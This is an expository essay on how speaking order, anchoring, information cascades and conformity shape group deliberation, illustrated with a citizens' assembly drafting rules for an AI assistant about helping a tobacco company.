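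Claims for damages are closer to this situation, because the number comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. Chapman and Bornstein (1996) varied how much the plaintiff asked for in an injury case, and mock jurors awarded more compensation when the plaintiff asked for more. Some of the increase could be reasonable, since the jurors may have taken a large request as a sign of a serious injury, but a plaintiff can exploit that inference.

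When the number describes what other people did, anchoring is hard to separate from conformity. In *Others' opinions count, but not all of them*, Hysenbelli, Rubaltelli and Rumiati gave people either a high or a low figure for the average donation others had made to charity. Those who saw the high figure were willing to donate significantly more. They may have adjusted from the figure or wanted to do what others do.

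None of these experiments involved a written rule, and a sentence has no obvious scale to adjust along. Röseler and colleagues cite an experiment by Yik and colleagues (2019) in which people judged the feelings of characters in stories, with words as anchors. The anchors had more influence on people under time pressure, as the adjustment account predicts. This is some reason to think that words can anchor a judgement, but judging feelings in a story is very different from drafting a clause about tobacco.

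### When the whole group shares the anchor

In a consultation, everyone may read the same draft. A shared draft pushes every group the same way, like the first speaker in the earlier example whose rating is always 8. Adding participants can't correct this, so any correction has to come from what the members say to one another. If a draft that amounts to a rating of 8 pulled as strongly as the wheel did, a group that would otherwise have averaged 5 would average about 6.1.

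The evidence that discussion corrects a shared anchor is mixed. *The anchoring-bias in groups* (de Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu, 2018) reports three studies of groups making numerical decisions. Cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors, but less so when they had to account for how they reached their decision or when their members had competitive motives. The anchor influenced members' individual preferences quickly and early, and there was no evidence that it distorted the information they exchanged. When the anchor is a draft, facts that count against it may therefore still come out in discussion, but a private poll taken after everyone has read the draft would record opinions it has already shifted.

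Discussion seems to help most with factual questions. *Are groups 'less behavioral'?* (2017) reports that groups were less biased than individuals on questions of general knowledge, though not free of bias, but just as biased when they estimated probabilities or set prices. This is discouraging for AI rules, because a member who knows the answer can correct a factual mistake but can't settle a question of value in the same way. *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts* reports a slightly more hopeful result. Groups were again about as susceptible as individuals, but discussion let people move further from the anchor than they had alone.

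Anchoring might be stronger in a group where everyone trusts the same member. In *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024) put students into 31 groups of four based on whose competence they trusted. In ten of the groups, everyone trusted one member and nobody else. These groups were more anchored than students working alone, and the researchers noticed that the trusted member's opinion tended to spread through the group. With so few groups, the overall difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07), so the result is at most a hint. If it holds up, a draft could gain influence simply because it had persuaded the member everyone trusts.

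### Primacy, framing and defaults

Several other effects can look like anchoring. One is primacy in memory, the tendency to remember the first items in a series better than those in the middle. After twelve speeches, a participant may remember the first argument but not the sixth. A written list of all the arguments would remove most of that advantage, but an anchor would still influence people who can see it clearly, perhaps just as much if they read it a minute before voting.

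Framing changes how a question describes the same options. Klein and colleagues recount a study by Rugg (1941) in which 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, while only 46% said it should forbid them. Neither question contains a starting value. Similarly, a vote on whether to allow an assistant to write the tobacco company's business plan might come out differently from a vote on whether to forbid it.

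A default is what happens if people do nothing. If the company's clause stays in force unless 60% of participants vote to replace it, the voting rule gives the clause an advantage, even if nobody has read it. Making everyone choose between the clause and an alternative would remove the default but leave the anchor. In practice, defaults and anchors often occur together, because people can read a default as a recommendation. In one set of field experiments that Ioannidis and colleagues include in their comparison, customers who could pay what they wanted paid about 13% more on average when the default amount was high.

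Question order can affect answers even without an anchor. Hyman and Sheatsley (1950) found that Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first answered a question about whether communist countries should admit American reporters. The earlier question contained no value to adjust from, but it may have made people feel they ought to be even-handed. Klein and colleagues replicated the effect with questions about North Korea. The effect does not depend on speakers, so it could also occur in a survey that people answer alone.

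### A draft without a speaker, and a speaker without a draft

Suppose the organizers' briefing includes a draft clause under which the assistant should raise health concerns before it helps a tobacco company. All twelve members read it before anyone speaks. If the final rule stays close to the draft, anchoring is one possible cause. The draft could influence each reader directly, whatever the speaking order, so drawing the order by lot would not remove that influence. To measure it, organizers would have to give comparable groups different drafts, or give some groups no draft.

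In another version of the example, there is no draft and the nurse speaks first. She describes two of her patients and asks the group to keep them in mind, but she proposes no rule and gives no rating. If the group ends up favoring warnings more than it would have if she had spoken last, that is an order effect. Insufficient adjustment can't explain it, because she gave the others no value to adjust from. They may have taken up her topic, remembered her story best or deferred to her experience. The recall account makes the distinction from anchoring less clear, since a story can bring certain harms to mind much as a number brings matching evidence to mind. But if that counts as anchoring, the term covers almost any influence one remark has on the next.

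The first speaker often also provides an anchor, as the nurse would if she opened by saying that her rating is eight out of ten. Experimenters could separate the two effects by independently varying whether she speaks first or last and whether she names a rating. Other groups could see the same rating on a card that doesn't attribute it to anyone. If speaking first gave her extra influence even when she named no rating, banning opening proposals would not be enough, and organizers would have to change the speaking order.

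## Why speaking first can pay even in a group without cognitive biases

Psychologists usually attribute anchoring to a weakness in individual judgement, such as adjusting too little from a starting value. Some philosophers argue that the first speaker would have an advantage even among people with no such weakness. If members revise their opinions after each speech, only the first speaker announces an opinion that nobody else has influenced. The second speaker's opinion has moved toward the first speaker's, and the third speaker's has moved toward both.

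### An illustration with three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are deciding, on a scale from 0 to 10, how permissive an assistant should be with legal but harmful businesses. Ana starts at 9, Ben at 3 and Cleo at 0, so their average is 4. They speak in that order. Each speaker announces their current score, and the two listeners then move halfway toward it.

| Step | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
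| Before anyone speaks | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Ana announces 9 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Ben announces 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Cleo announces 5.25 | 6.375 | 5.625 | 5.25 |

After one round, the average is (6.375 + 5.625 + 5.25)/3 = 5.75. Cleo heard Ana's opinion twice, first directly and then through Ben's score of 6, half of which came from Ana.

Each final score is a mixture of the three starting scores:

- Ana: 5/8 × 9 + 2/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 0 = 6.375
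- Ben: 4/8 × 9 + 3/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 0 = 5.625
- Cleo: 4/8 × 9 + 2/8 × 3 + 2/8 × 0 = 5.25

Ana's starting opinion therefore has a weight of (5 + 4 + 4)/24 = 13/24 in the group average, Ben's has 7/24 and Cleo's has 4/24. Equal influence would give each of them 8/24.

In the reverse order, Cleo announces 0 first, which moves Ben to 1.5 and Ana to 4.5. Ben announces 1.5, which moves Cleo to 0.75 and Ana to 3. Ana announces 3, which moves Cleo to 1.875 and Ben to 2.25. The average is (3 + 2.25 + 1.875)/3, or about 2.4. The two orders give results 3.4 points apart, although the people and their starting opinions are the same.

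The size of this gap depends on how far the listeners move. If they move a fraction a of the way, the starting opinion of the person who speaks in position i, out of n people, has this weight in the average after one round:

a(1 − a)^(i−1) + (1 − a)^n / n

The first term shrinks with each position, so earlier speakers have more weight for any a between 0 and 1. But if Ana, Ben and Cleo moved only a fifth of the way, the two orders would end at about 4.3 and 3.7, a gap of less than 0.7 points.

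The advantage also depends on speakers announcing their revised opinions. Suppose they read out their starting scores instead, while listeners still move halfway toward each score they hear. With Ana first, the group ends at 3.25, below the plain average. Cleo, who spoke last, now has the largest weight (5/12, against 3/12 for Ana), because each speech dilutes the earlier ones and nobody passes Ana's opinion on. Revising after every speech therefore favors the first speaker only if later speakers also repeat part of what they have heard as their own opinion.

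### A model with more and less reliable members

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, studied a fuller version of this process, in which a group has to settle on a number. Each member has a reliability score between 0 and 1 for how good they are at finding the right value, and a second score for how well they judge other people's reliability. Someone with a second score of 0.8, for example, estimates a colleague's reliability to within 0.2.

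Members sort themselves and one another into high, medium and low reliability, and respond to each speech accordingly:

- If the speaker seems equally reliable, the listener moves halfway.
- If the speaker seems one level higher, the listener moves three quarters of the way. If the speaker seems one level lower, the listener moves one quarter.
- If the speaker seems two levels higher, the listener adopts the speaker's number. If the speaker seems two levels lower, the listener ignores it.

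A listener who moves toward a more reliable speaker also counts as more reliable from then on. Everyone speaks once per round, in a fixed order. Between rounds, members get better at judging one another, which represents what they would learn from hearing reasons. The discussion ends when they agree. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, the outcome is a plain average of their positions.

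When all members regard one another as equally reliable (*peers*), only the first rule applies and the process is the same as in the illustration. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad proved that such a group always converges on a consensus, and that each speaker's starting opinion counts more toward it than the next speaker's. Their proof implies that the weight halves with each position. If Ana, Ben and Cleo kept going, their weights would approach 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and they would agree on 6. If they spoke in the reverse order, they would agree on about 2.1.

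Adding more people barely dilutes the first speaker's influence. In a group of n people, the first speaker's weight is 2^(n−1)/(2^n − 1), which is more than one half, while the last of twelve speakers has a weight of 1/4,095. For a group of twelve, w, the pull of the first speaker in the earlier formula for a group's decision, would be about 0.45, more than twice the invented value of 0.2. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also proved that earlier speakers keep their advantage if listeners move slightly more or less than halfway.

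Groups whose members differed in reliability were simulated 100,000 times per setting, with 5 to 41 members, to count how often the consensus was closest to the first speaker's starting value. A member with a reliability of 0.85 and less reliable colleagues did much better speaking first than in the middle or last. The first speaker had an advantage even with a reliability of 0.6 when everyone else had 0.9. Using seven or ten levels of reliability instead of three weakened the advantage when the first speaker was clearly less reliable than most, but didn't remove it. The advantage disappears in the extreme case where highly reliable listeners ignore a very unreliable first speaker.

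### Rankings instead of numbers

A group writing a rule often has to choose among options that don't lie on a numerical scale. Rafiee Rad and colleagues therefore modeled people who rank three options. In the tobacco case, for example, the assistant could write the business plan, write it with a health warning, or refuse. With ties allowed, there are 13 possible rankings, and each simulated member starts with one at random.

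Members announce their rankings in a fixed order. After each announcement, every listener switches to the ranking r′ that minimizes

√[w × d(speaker's ranking, r′)² + (1 − w) × d(own ranking, r′)²]

Here d is the distance between two rankings, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the listener gives the speaker. This w describes a single listener's response, whereas the earlier w described the whole group's decision. The rule keeps each change of mind as small as possible, given how far the listener is willing to defer. The researchers call the members rational in that sense.

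One of their three distance measures adds 2 for each pair of options that two rankings put in opposite order, and 1 for each pair that is tied in only one of them. Suppose a listener prefers the plain business plan to the plan with a warning, the speaker prefers the reverse, and both put refusal last, so the distance between their rankings is 2. If w is between 1/4 and 3/4, the listener ends up ranking the two plans as tied. If w is lower, the listener's ranking doesn't change, and if w is higher, the listener adopts the speaker's ranking.

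The researchers simulated about 75,000 deliberations in groups of 3 to 99. Each speaker's social influence was represented by a weight that was the same for every listener. Majority votes between pairs of options then produced the group's final ranking. The main outcome was the distance between this ranking and each member's starting one, as a percentage of the maximum distance.

Speaking first brought the final ranking 21.7 percentage points closer to a member's own starting ranking, on average. Having the highest social weight brought it only 2.4 points closer. The advantage of speaking first was larger under the other two distance measures, at 24.6 and 29.3 points.

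This comparison can understate the importance of social influence. First speakers with no weight had a disadvantage of about 4 points, while those with the maximum weight had an advantage of about 47. The people who gained little from influence were mainly later speakers, because their own rankings had already moved by the time they could use it. In groups of three, where nobody waits long, the final ranking was closest to the most influential member's starting ranking in 63.6% of runs and to the first speaker's in 54%, counting ties for both.

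The advantage shrinks quickly for later speakers. In groups of 51, speaking first brought the result 21.7 points closer than speaking last did, speaking second 10.5, third 4.8 and fourth 1.5. After that, position made no difference. The first three figures roughly halve each time, much like the weights in a group of peers, which makes sense because the simulated listeners gave speakers an average weight of one half.

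That average is probably too high for real people. When the researchers capped the weight at one half, so that members trusted themselves at least as much as anyone else, the advantage of speaking first fell from 21.7 to 4.7 points. The smaller advantage would worry an organizer much less, but it was still five times as large as the effect of having the highest weight.

Another simulation gives listeners a reason to move less than halfway toward a speaker's estimate. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* (Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq, 2018) modeled three people who estimate a number and revise their estimates after each speech. Equally skilled members were most accurate when listeners moved about a fifth of the way. In a separate comparison, averaging their starting estimates was more accurate than discussion. Discussion did better when skills differed and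 members had time to learn whom to follow.

Moussaïd and colleagues also found that early speakers had more influence within a single discussion, while late speakers gained influence over a long series of discussions. Late speakers had improved their estimates by listening before they announced them, so the others overrated their skill. A standing panel might develop this pattern, but a public assembly that meets once would not have time to.

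### More coherent group preferences

One apparent benefit of the first speaker's influence is that it may help a group avoid incoherent majority votes, which can occur even when every voter is consistent. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group then has no consistent ranking to write into a rule.

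Such cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line, such as from permissive to restrictive, and everyone has a favorite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. *Single-plateaued* preferences also allow ties for favorite. Some supporters of deliberation argue that talking helps people see a question along the same line, and so makes a coherent result more likely.

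In the simulations, Rafiee Rad and colleagues measured the share of a group whose preferences were single-plateaued along the same line. Deliberation increased this share, and it ended up higher in runs where the first speaker had more influence. It was about 23 percentage points higher when the first speaker's starting ranking was at least as close to the final result as anyone else's. A group in which everyone copied the first speaker would have perfectly coherent preferences, so part of the coherence may come from people moving toward the same person without reaching any shared understanding of the question.

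When a question has no independently correct answer, Rafiee Rad and colleagues think the unfairness of giving the first speaker an arbitrary advantage can outweigh the gain in coherence. Whoever sets the order could also steer the result. When there is a correct answer, the advantage could help if the first speaker is an expert, but it could also give a mistaken opinion more weight.

### Do the assumptions hold?

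In these simulated groups, members announce numbers or rankings and the others adjust theirs in response, but they never exchange reasons. Rafiee Rad and colleagues accept that many theorists consider reasons essential to deliberation. They conjecture that speaking first would still be an advantage if members gave reasons, because early reasons might carry more weight than later ones.

This conjecture seems doubtful, because reasons could help listeners avoid counting the same opinion twice. When Ben announces 6, Cleo can't tell from the number that half of it came from Ana. If he says he moved up because of Ana's point about lecturing adults, Cleo can recognize a point she has already considered. Listeners who knew exactly how the others revise could even do this with numbers alone. Cleo could work out that Ben started at 2 × 6 − 9 = 3. The group could then recover all three starting scores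 and settle on their average of 4.

For estimates of fact, the claim that the advantage arises among "fully rational" people is too strong. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call their group members boundedly rational, and acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether peers should move halfway toward one another. Their result still shows that the advantage can arise without the usual psychological biases if people take one another's opinions at face value and miss the overlap between them. The claim is harder to judge for preferences, because moving toward someone's ranking twice isn't a mistake if one simply wants to agree with them.

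The simulated members do want to agree, to varying degrees. They may ignore a speaker but never move away from the speaker's opinion, so the simulations exclude groups that polarize. Rafiee Rad and colleagues treat this willingness to move as given, neither rational nor irrational, and the fall to 4.7 points shows how much the result depends on it. Participants in Meta's forums didn't have to agree, so they had less reason to change their opinions than jurors who need a unanimous verdict.

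Members also revise their opinions after every announcement. If Ana, Ben and Cleo instead wrote down their scores, saw all three at once and each moved halfway toward the average of the other two, they would end at 5.25, 3.75 and 3. The group average would still be 4, with no speaking order to influence it. Rafiee Rad and colleagues reply that waiting until everyone has spoken is unrealistic, because people have limited attention and memory and are often influenced without noticing. They leave open whether a fully rational person would have the patience to wait.

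The researchers' reply is plausible as a description of people, but it weakens the contrast between structural and psychological explanations. If members revise too early because they can't remember twelve opinions, a psychological limit is part of the cause, and the structure of the discussion determines who benefits from it. The researchers expect the advantage of speaking first to shrink as members become more willing to wait, but they haven't simulated this or the other remedies they suggest.

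### A wider range of ways to change one's mind

Both models assume a particular rule for changing one's mind, so their results might depend on it. Leyva Galano dropped this assumption in *Anchoring in deliberations of structured groups* (2024), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Hartmann. He let listeners switch to any opinion, with randomly chosen probabilities, and ended the debate as soon as everyone agreed. On average, a group was more likely to agree on the first speaker's opinion than on any other single opinion.

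The gap was about 25 percentage points with two speakers, two possible opinions and one round, but it shrinks rapidly as groups grow. For twelve speakers, Leyva Galano's formula gives about 0.05 points, partly because random changes of mind almost never bring twelve people into agreement. His result therefore supports a first-speaker advantage across many kinds of debate, but it is little help in estimating the size of that advantage in an assembly.

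Unlike in the illustration, the advantage here comes from the chance that everyone agrees right after the first speech. The group can become unanimous at that point only by joining the first speaker, so any such chance favors that person. When Leyva Galano limited this chance, the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. In the smallest case, the first speaker had the better odds in 69% of simulated debates when the chance was capped at 75%, and in 29% when it was capped at 25%. A dozen strangers discussing AI rules would rarely all agree after one speech, so this mechanism probably has little effect on them.

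### Evidence from real groups

In a 2017 draft of *Anchoring in Deliberations*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad wrote that the effect "undoubtably appears in real deliberating groups". In the 2018 version, they reported that an intensive search had found no established empirical evidence for it, only anecdotes and hints from research on company boards. Leyva Galano found no standard evidence in 2024 either.

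Moussaïd and colleagues, by contrast, call the first speaker's greater influence an empirical fact. They cite a management textbook by Max Bazerman, but Hartmann and Rafiee Rad say an earlier edition of the same book only hints at the effect. Rafiee Rad and colleagues describe anchoring as well documented, but they rely mainly on psychological experiments about starting values.

Newer experiments on groups haven't closed this gap. De Wilde and colleagues and Palombi and colleagues also studied the pull of a starting value. So did *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias*, with an encouraging result. None of these studies shows that people gain influence by speaking first. The modelers may have missed relevant work, however. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad cite no experiments on the order in which jurors speak.

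Their 2017 draft also argued that experiments alone can't show whether rational people would give the first speaker an advantage, because researchers can't assume that their participants are rational. Experiments can still test the proposed mechanism. Researchers could ask members for a private rating before the discussion and after every speech. Members of some groups would announce their current ratings, while members of others would read out their original ones. If repeated opinions cause the advantage, it should disappear or pass to the last speaker in the groups that read out original ratings. If the first speaker keeps the advantage in those groups, deference or better memory for the opening speech would be a more likely explanation.

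## Information cascades and conformity

In the averaging models, listeners move partway toward each speaker. People may also set their own evidence aside entirely and repeat what earlier speakers said, because that is the best way to be right. Economists call a run of such copying an *information cascade*. People in a cascade stop revealing what they know themselves.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants. Restaurant A initially has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip, leaving A's slight initial advantage, so the second person goes there too. The third person learns nothing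 from the second choice and is in the same position. Everyone ends up at A, although the tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

### How a cascade starts

Suppose eleven assembly members have to answer a factual question about the tobacco case: would a health warning make some users drop their plans? Yes and no are equally likely at the outset. Each member has one piece of private evidence, or *signal*, which points to the right answer two-thirds of the time. They answer aloud in turn without giving reasons, and each wants their own answer to be right.

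A signal for yes doubles the odds of yes, and a signal for no halves them.

1. The first speaker follows their own signal.
2. If the second speaker's signal disagrees with the first answer, the two cancel out. Suppose, as Banerjee does, that people follow their own signal when the odds are even. The second answer then also reveals a signal.
3. If the first two both said yes, the odds of yes are 4 to 1. A signal for no would only reduce them to 2 to 1, so the third speaker says yes regardless.
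4. The fourth speaker knows that the third would have said yes anyway. The odds are still 4 to 1, so the fourth says yes, and so does everyone after that.

If the first two disagree, their signals cancel out and the third speaker starts afresh.

The first two signals are both right with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with a probability of 1/9. They disagree in the remaining 4/9 of cases. Right cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, and in the long run one cascade in five is wrong. If signals are right with probability p, the share of wrong cascades is

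(1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten speakers is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%.

If the eleven members wrote down their answers in secret, the majority would be wrong about 12% of the time. When they answer aloud, it is wrong about 20% of the time. With 101 members, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time in secret, but still about 20% of the time aloud. It is still reasonable for each member to follow the others, because a member who ignored them would be wrong one time in three.

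The exact share of cascades that are wrong depends on what people do when the odds are even. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) assumes that they toss a coin. The second person's answer is then a less reliable guide to that person's signal, and two in seven cascades are wrong.

### Cascades in the laboratory

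Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), using signals that were also right two times in three. They chose at random between an urn with two light balls and one dark ball and an urn with two dark balls and one light ball. Six people each saw one ball from the chosen urn in private, then announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and were paid for a correct guess. Cascades formed in roughly seven out of ten rounds in which they were possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

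Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the finding. They extended the experiment to majority rule and to a setting that rewarded people for matching others' reports, and observed substantial cascades.

Strangers can therefore copy one another even when they have no reason to please anyone. But the experiments made copying unusually easy to justify, because participants knew exactly how reliable each signal was and couldn't explain their guesses. Members of an assembly have to judge how much the nurse or the shopkeeper knows, but they can ask them to explain their views.

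### Following others to be accepted

*Conformity* means moving toward others' stated views in order to be right or to be accepted. Psychologists call the wish to be right informational influence and the wish to be accepted normative influence. A cascade involves only informational influence. According to OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally changes what people privately believe. Someone who only wants to be accepted can agree aloud and keep their original opinion.

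In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines, a task easy enough that they had little need of other people's help. The other members of the group were working for Asch, and the participant had to answer aloud just after the others had all given the same wrong answer. All About Psychology's *Would You Go Along With The Crowd* reports that participants gave the group's wrong answer about 37% of the time, and that roughly three quarters did so at least once. Of 37 people who judged the lines alone, 35 made no mistakes.

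Later researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions* notes that conformity has declined somewhat in North America since the 1950s and varies somewhat between cultures, but is considerable everywhere.

A single ally made it much easier for participants to resist the majority. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes a version in which the other members began with correct answers and switched to the wrong answer one at a time. Participants could stay independent as long as one other person still disagreed with the group. In another version, the ally gave correct answers for a while and then left for an appointment. Participants made some errors after the ally left, but fewer than when the ally joined the majority.

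These results suggest that speaking order could matter even when nobody learns anything from anyone else. Suppose two of twelve members oppose a warning in the tobacco case. If one of them speaks second, the other will have an ally whenever their turn comes. If they speak eleventh and twelfth, the eleventh speaker faces ten people who agree with each other and may give in, leaving the twelfth to face eleven. Asch did not test this, and his groups were unanimous by design, which real groups seldom are on contested questions.

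In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* separated two motives for conformity, the wish to meet others' expectations and the use of others' answers as evidence. Deutsch and Gerard criticized earlier researchers for using "group" influence to cover many different social factors. Some of their participants judged lines face to face, as in Asch's experiments. Others sat behind partitions and answered anonymously by pressing a button, so that nobody could hold an answer against them. Anonymity reduced conformity but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that both motives were at work. Conformity rose when the group could win a prize for making few mistakes. It fell sharply when participants wrote down their own judgement before learning the others' answers.

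The private final survey in Meta's forums should therefore reduce the pressure to agree in order to be accepted, but it would not undo a cascade, because people who copied others in order to be right would give the same answer in private. Comparing the same people's public and private answers would show roughly how much of their public agreement was insincere.

### Wanting to look well informed

Concern for reputation gives experts another reason to agree. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models a committee of experts who care only about their reputation for being well informed. Each expert has a signal that is right with a known probability r, and speaks once. Observers later learn the truth and judge each expert by whether their statement was correct.

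If q is the current probability of yes, an expert's statement is informative only when q lies between 1 − r and r. Outside that range, an expert whose signal goes against the prevailing opinion concludes that the signal is probably mistaken. To avoid looking incompetent, the expert says what everyone expects. Listeners know this, so they learn nothing from the statement, as in a cascade, although the expert's motive is different.

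So it matters who speaks first. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows. An old remedy is to let junior members begin, as the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, did in capital cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this rule is sometimes a mistake, because several juniors who agree can silence a more expert colleague.

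One of their examples has four experts, from A, the least reliable, to D, the most reliable. Each expert's signal multiplies the odds of the answer it favors, by 5/3 for A, 9/5 for B, 25/9 for C and 5 for D. Suppose the signals of A, B and C favor yes and D's favors no. Together, the four signals favor yes by 5 to 3. The table gives the odds of yes after each statement.

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Decision |
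|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A says yes: 5/3 | B says yes: 3 | C says yes, but would have anyway: 3 | D says no: 3/5 | No |
| A, B, D, C | A says yes: 5/3 | B says yes: 3 | D says no: 3/5 | C says yes: 5/3 | Yes |

In the first order, C's evidence is too weak to overturn odds of 3 to 1, so C's statement carries no information. Letting D speak before C solves the problem. With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, there may be no order that solves it. Once the first two agree, their combined evidence outweighs any other expert's, even though the remaining three or more may all have evidence against their conclusion.

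If yes and no start out equally likely, the experts in this model do best by submitting their opinions at the same time. Speaking in turn can be better when one answer is much more likely at the start, because a weaker expert may have nothing credible to say until a stronger one has brought the odds closer to even. Speaking in turn can also help when experts know their own ability. A late speaker who contradicts an early one is then more likely to have strong evidence, since a less able expert would often avoid the risk of disagreeing.

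Speakers with known biases can also help keep a discussion going. If opinion already favors a permissive rule, a cautious expert without strong views may go along with it, but someone known to favor strict rules is willing to speak against it. However, a speaker who is too extreme will say the same thing whatever the evidence and convince nobody.

The model fits an expert panel, such as a drug advisory committee, better than a group of citizens. Still, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a similar motive natural in ordinary conversation, where people have little effect on the outcome but would like to seem knowledgeable. They also suggest that more visibility to outsiders might increase conformity. A company that livestreamed an assembly for transparency might therefore learn less of what the assembly's members know.

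### One early vote on a website

Unlike the laboratory experiments above, the one in *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) took place on a news site where users posted comments and voted them up or down. The researchers randomly gave some new comments a single up-vote and others a single down-vote, and left the rest alone. Because the assignment was random, differences in quality can't explain the results. The experiment lasted five months and involved 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

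The fake up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. The fake down-vote had no comparable effect, because other users corrected it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the sequence of steps that led to it.

A simple cascade would not produce this asymmetry, since an early no should be as persuasive as an early yes. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to changed opinions, more people voting on the altered comments, and a general tendency to vote up on the site. The effect also varied by topic. Because of the asymmetry, random early votes would raise ratings overall instead of canceling out, and the comments that happened to get an early up-vote would benefit.

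People who know more may be harder to sway. *Culling the herd* (2016) reports a randomized experiment with ratings on a video-on-demand service, where customers could learn about films elsewhere. It tentatively concludes that ratings are less prone to herding when people have enough outside information about quality. Participants judging a new clause about AI behavior have no reviews to consult, so those who can see a running tally, as Polis allows, may rely on it more than film viewers rely on ratings.

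### When a vote counts toward a group decision

In the basic cascade model, each person wants their own answer to be right. Members of an assembly may care instead about whether the group gets it right, which can remove their reason to copy others. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) studies voters who reason strategically about when their vote will matter.

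Suppose the eleven members now decide by majority vote, and the first two have voted yes. The third member's vote changes the result only if the other ten split five to five, which requires five of the eight later members to vote no. If everyone votes according to their own signal, the other ten signals then cancel out, so the third member should follow their own signal despite the two yes votes. If everyone reasons this way, the majority is wrong 12% of the time, the same as in a secret ballot.

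Dekel and Piccione proved a general version of this result for voters who choose between two options and are alike before they receive their information. In an *equilibrium*, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Any equilibrium of a simultaneous vote in which all voters use their information in the same way is also an equilibrium when they vote in any sequence. When a proposal needs unanimous support, essentially all the equilibria are the same in every sequence.

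This shows that voters can do worse when they vote in sequence, but need not. Dekel and Piccione mention work by Fey and by Wit on another equilibrium, in which members vote according to their own signals until one option leads by two votes, and then all vote for the leader. The theory does not determine which of the two equilibria a real group would reach. The result for majority votes does not hold if some members are known to be better informed than others, or if there are more than two options. It also requires people to imagine a tie when they see no sign of one, which many would find unnatural.

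Dekel and Piccione also leave out discussion and straw votes. Their argument is therefore a reason to worry less about a roll call at the end of a meeting, but it has little bearing on the conversation beforehand, when nobody's statement counts toward a majority.

### When speakers give reasons

A cascade depends on people hearing conclusions without the evidence behind them. Suppose the third speaker, after two yes answers, says, "I'll go with yes, but the smokers I know have always ignored warnings." The fourth speaker now knows of two signals for yes and one for no. If the fourth speaker's own signal also favors no, the evidence is balanced and the cascade is over. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the general point that when people can see earlier signals, enough contrary evidence will eventually change what they do, whereas a cascade based on choices alone never reverses by itself.

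Deliberation should therefore be less prone to cascades than a sequence of bare votes. The size of the difference depends on whether people mention evidence against their own position, and someone who has just agreed with the group has little reason to. The reputation model also assumes that experts can't prove what they claim to know, and a participant's personal experience is often just as hard to check.

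Cascades are also fragile, because they contain the evidence of only the first few people, however many have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public fact weaker than one person's signal can be enough to break a cascade. By contrast, agreement that people enforce by punishing dissent becomes more stable as more of them join. Organizers could therefore test which kind of agreement a group has by introducing a modest new fact halfway through. If this brings out disagreement in a group that had seemed united, its members were probably copying one another because they wanted to be right, rather than because they feared punishment.

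Public information released after a cascade has begun can only help, provided everyone's signals are equally reliable. Weak information released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the first person's choice then reveals less to the others. An inconclusive briefing could therefore do some harm if participants rely on it instead of their own knowledge.

### Private signals about values

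Cascade theory assumes that the right choice is the same for everyone. That assumption is reasonable for a question about whether warnings work, but less so for one about whether an assistant should lecture adults, because two people who knew all the same facts might still disagree. Someone who is sure of their own values learns nothing about them from other people's votes, so if they follow the group, they are probably doing it to be accepted.

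Most people have never thought about what an assistant should say to a tobacco company, though, and may be unsure of their opinion. They could treat their first reaction as a signal of what they would think after reflection. Other people's reactions would then be informative to the extent that those people share their values.

A small extension of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose first reactions match a person's own considered opinion two times in three, and each other member independently has a three-in-four chance of sharing the listener's considered opinion. Another member's reaction then matches the listener's considered opinion with probability 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3, or about 58%, so it multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 2. Two people who agree multiply the odds by 1.96, not quite enough to outweigh the listener's own reaction. Three multiply them by about 2.7, so copying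 begins after a lead of three instead of two. More diverse values would delay copying further. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how far people treat one another's moral reactions as evidence.

Even if no opinion is mistaken, a vote can be misleading if members copy earlier speakers. Suppose seven of twelve members would oppose a warning if each decided alone, but the first three to speak support it and the rest follow. The company would see a vote of twelve to none for the warning and might make it a firm rule.

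## How large the effect is in juries and other groups

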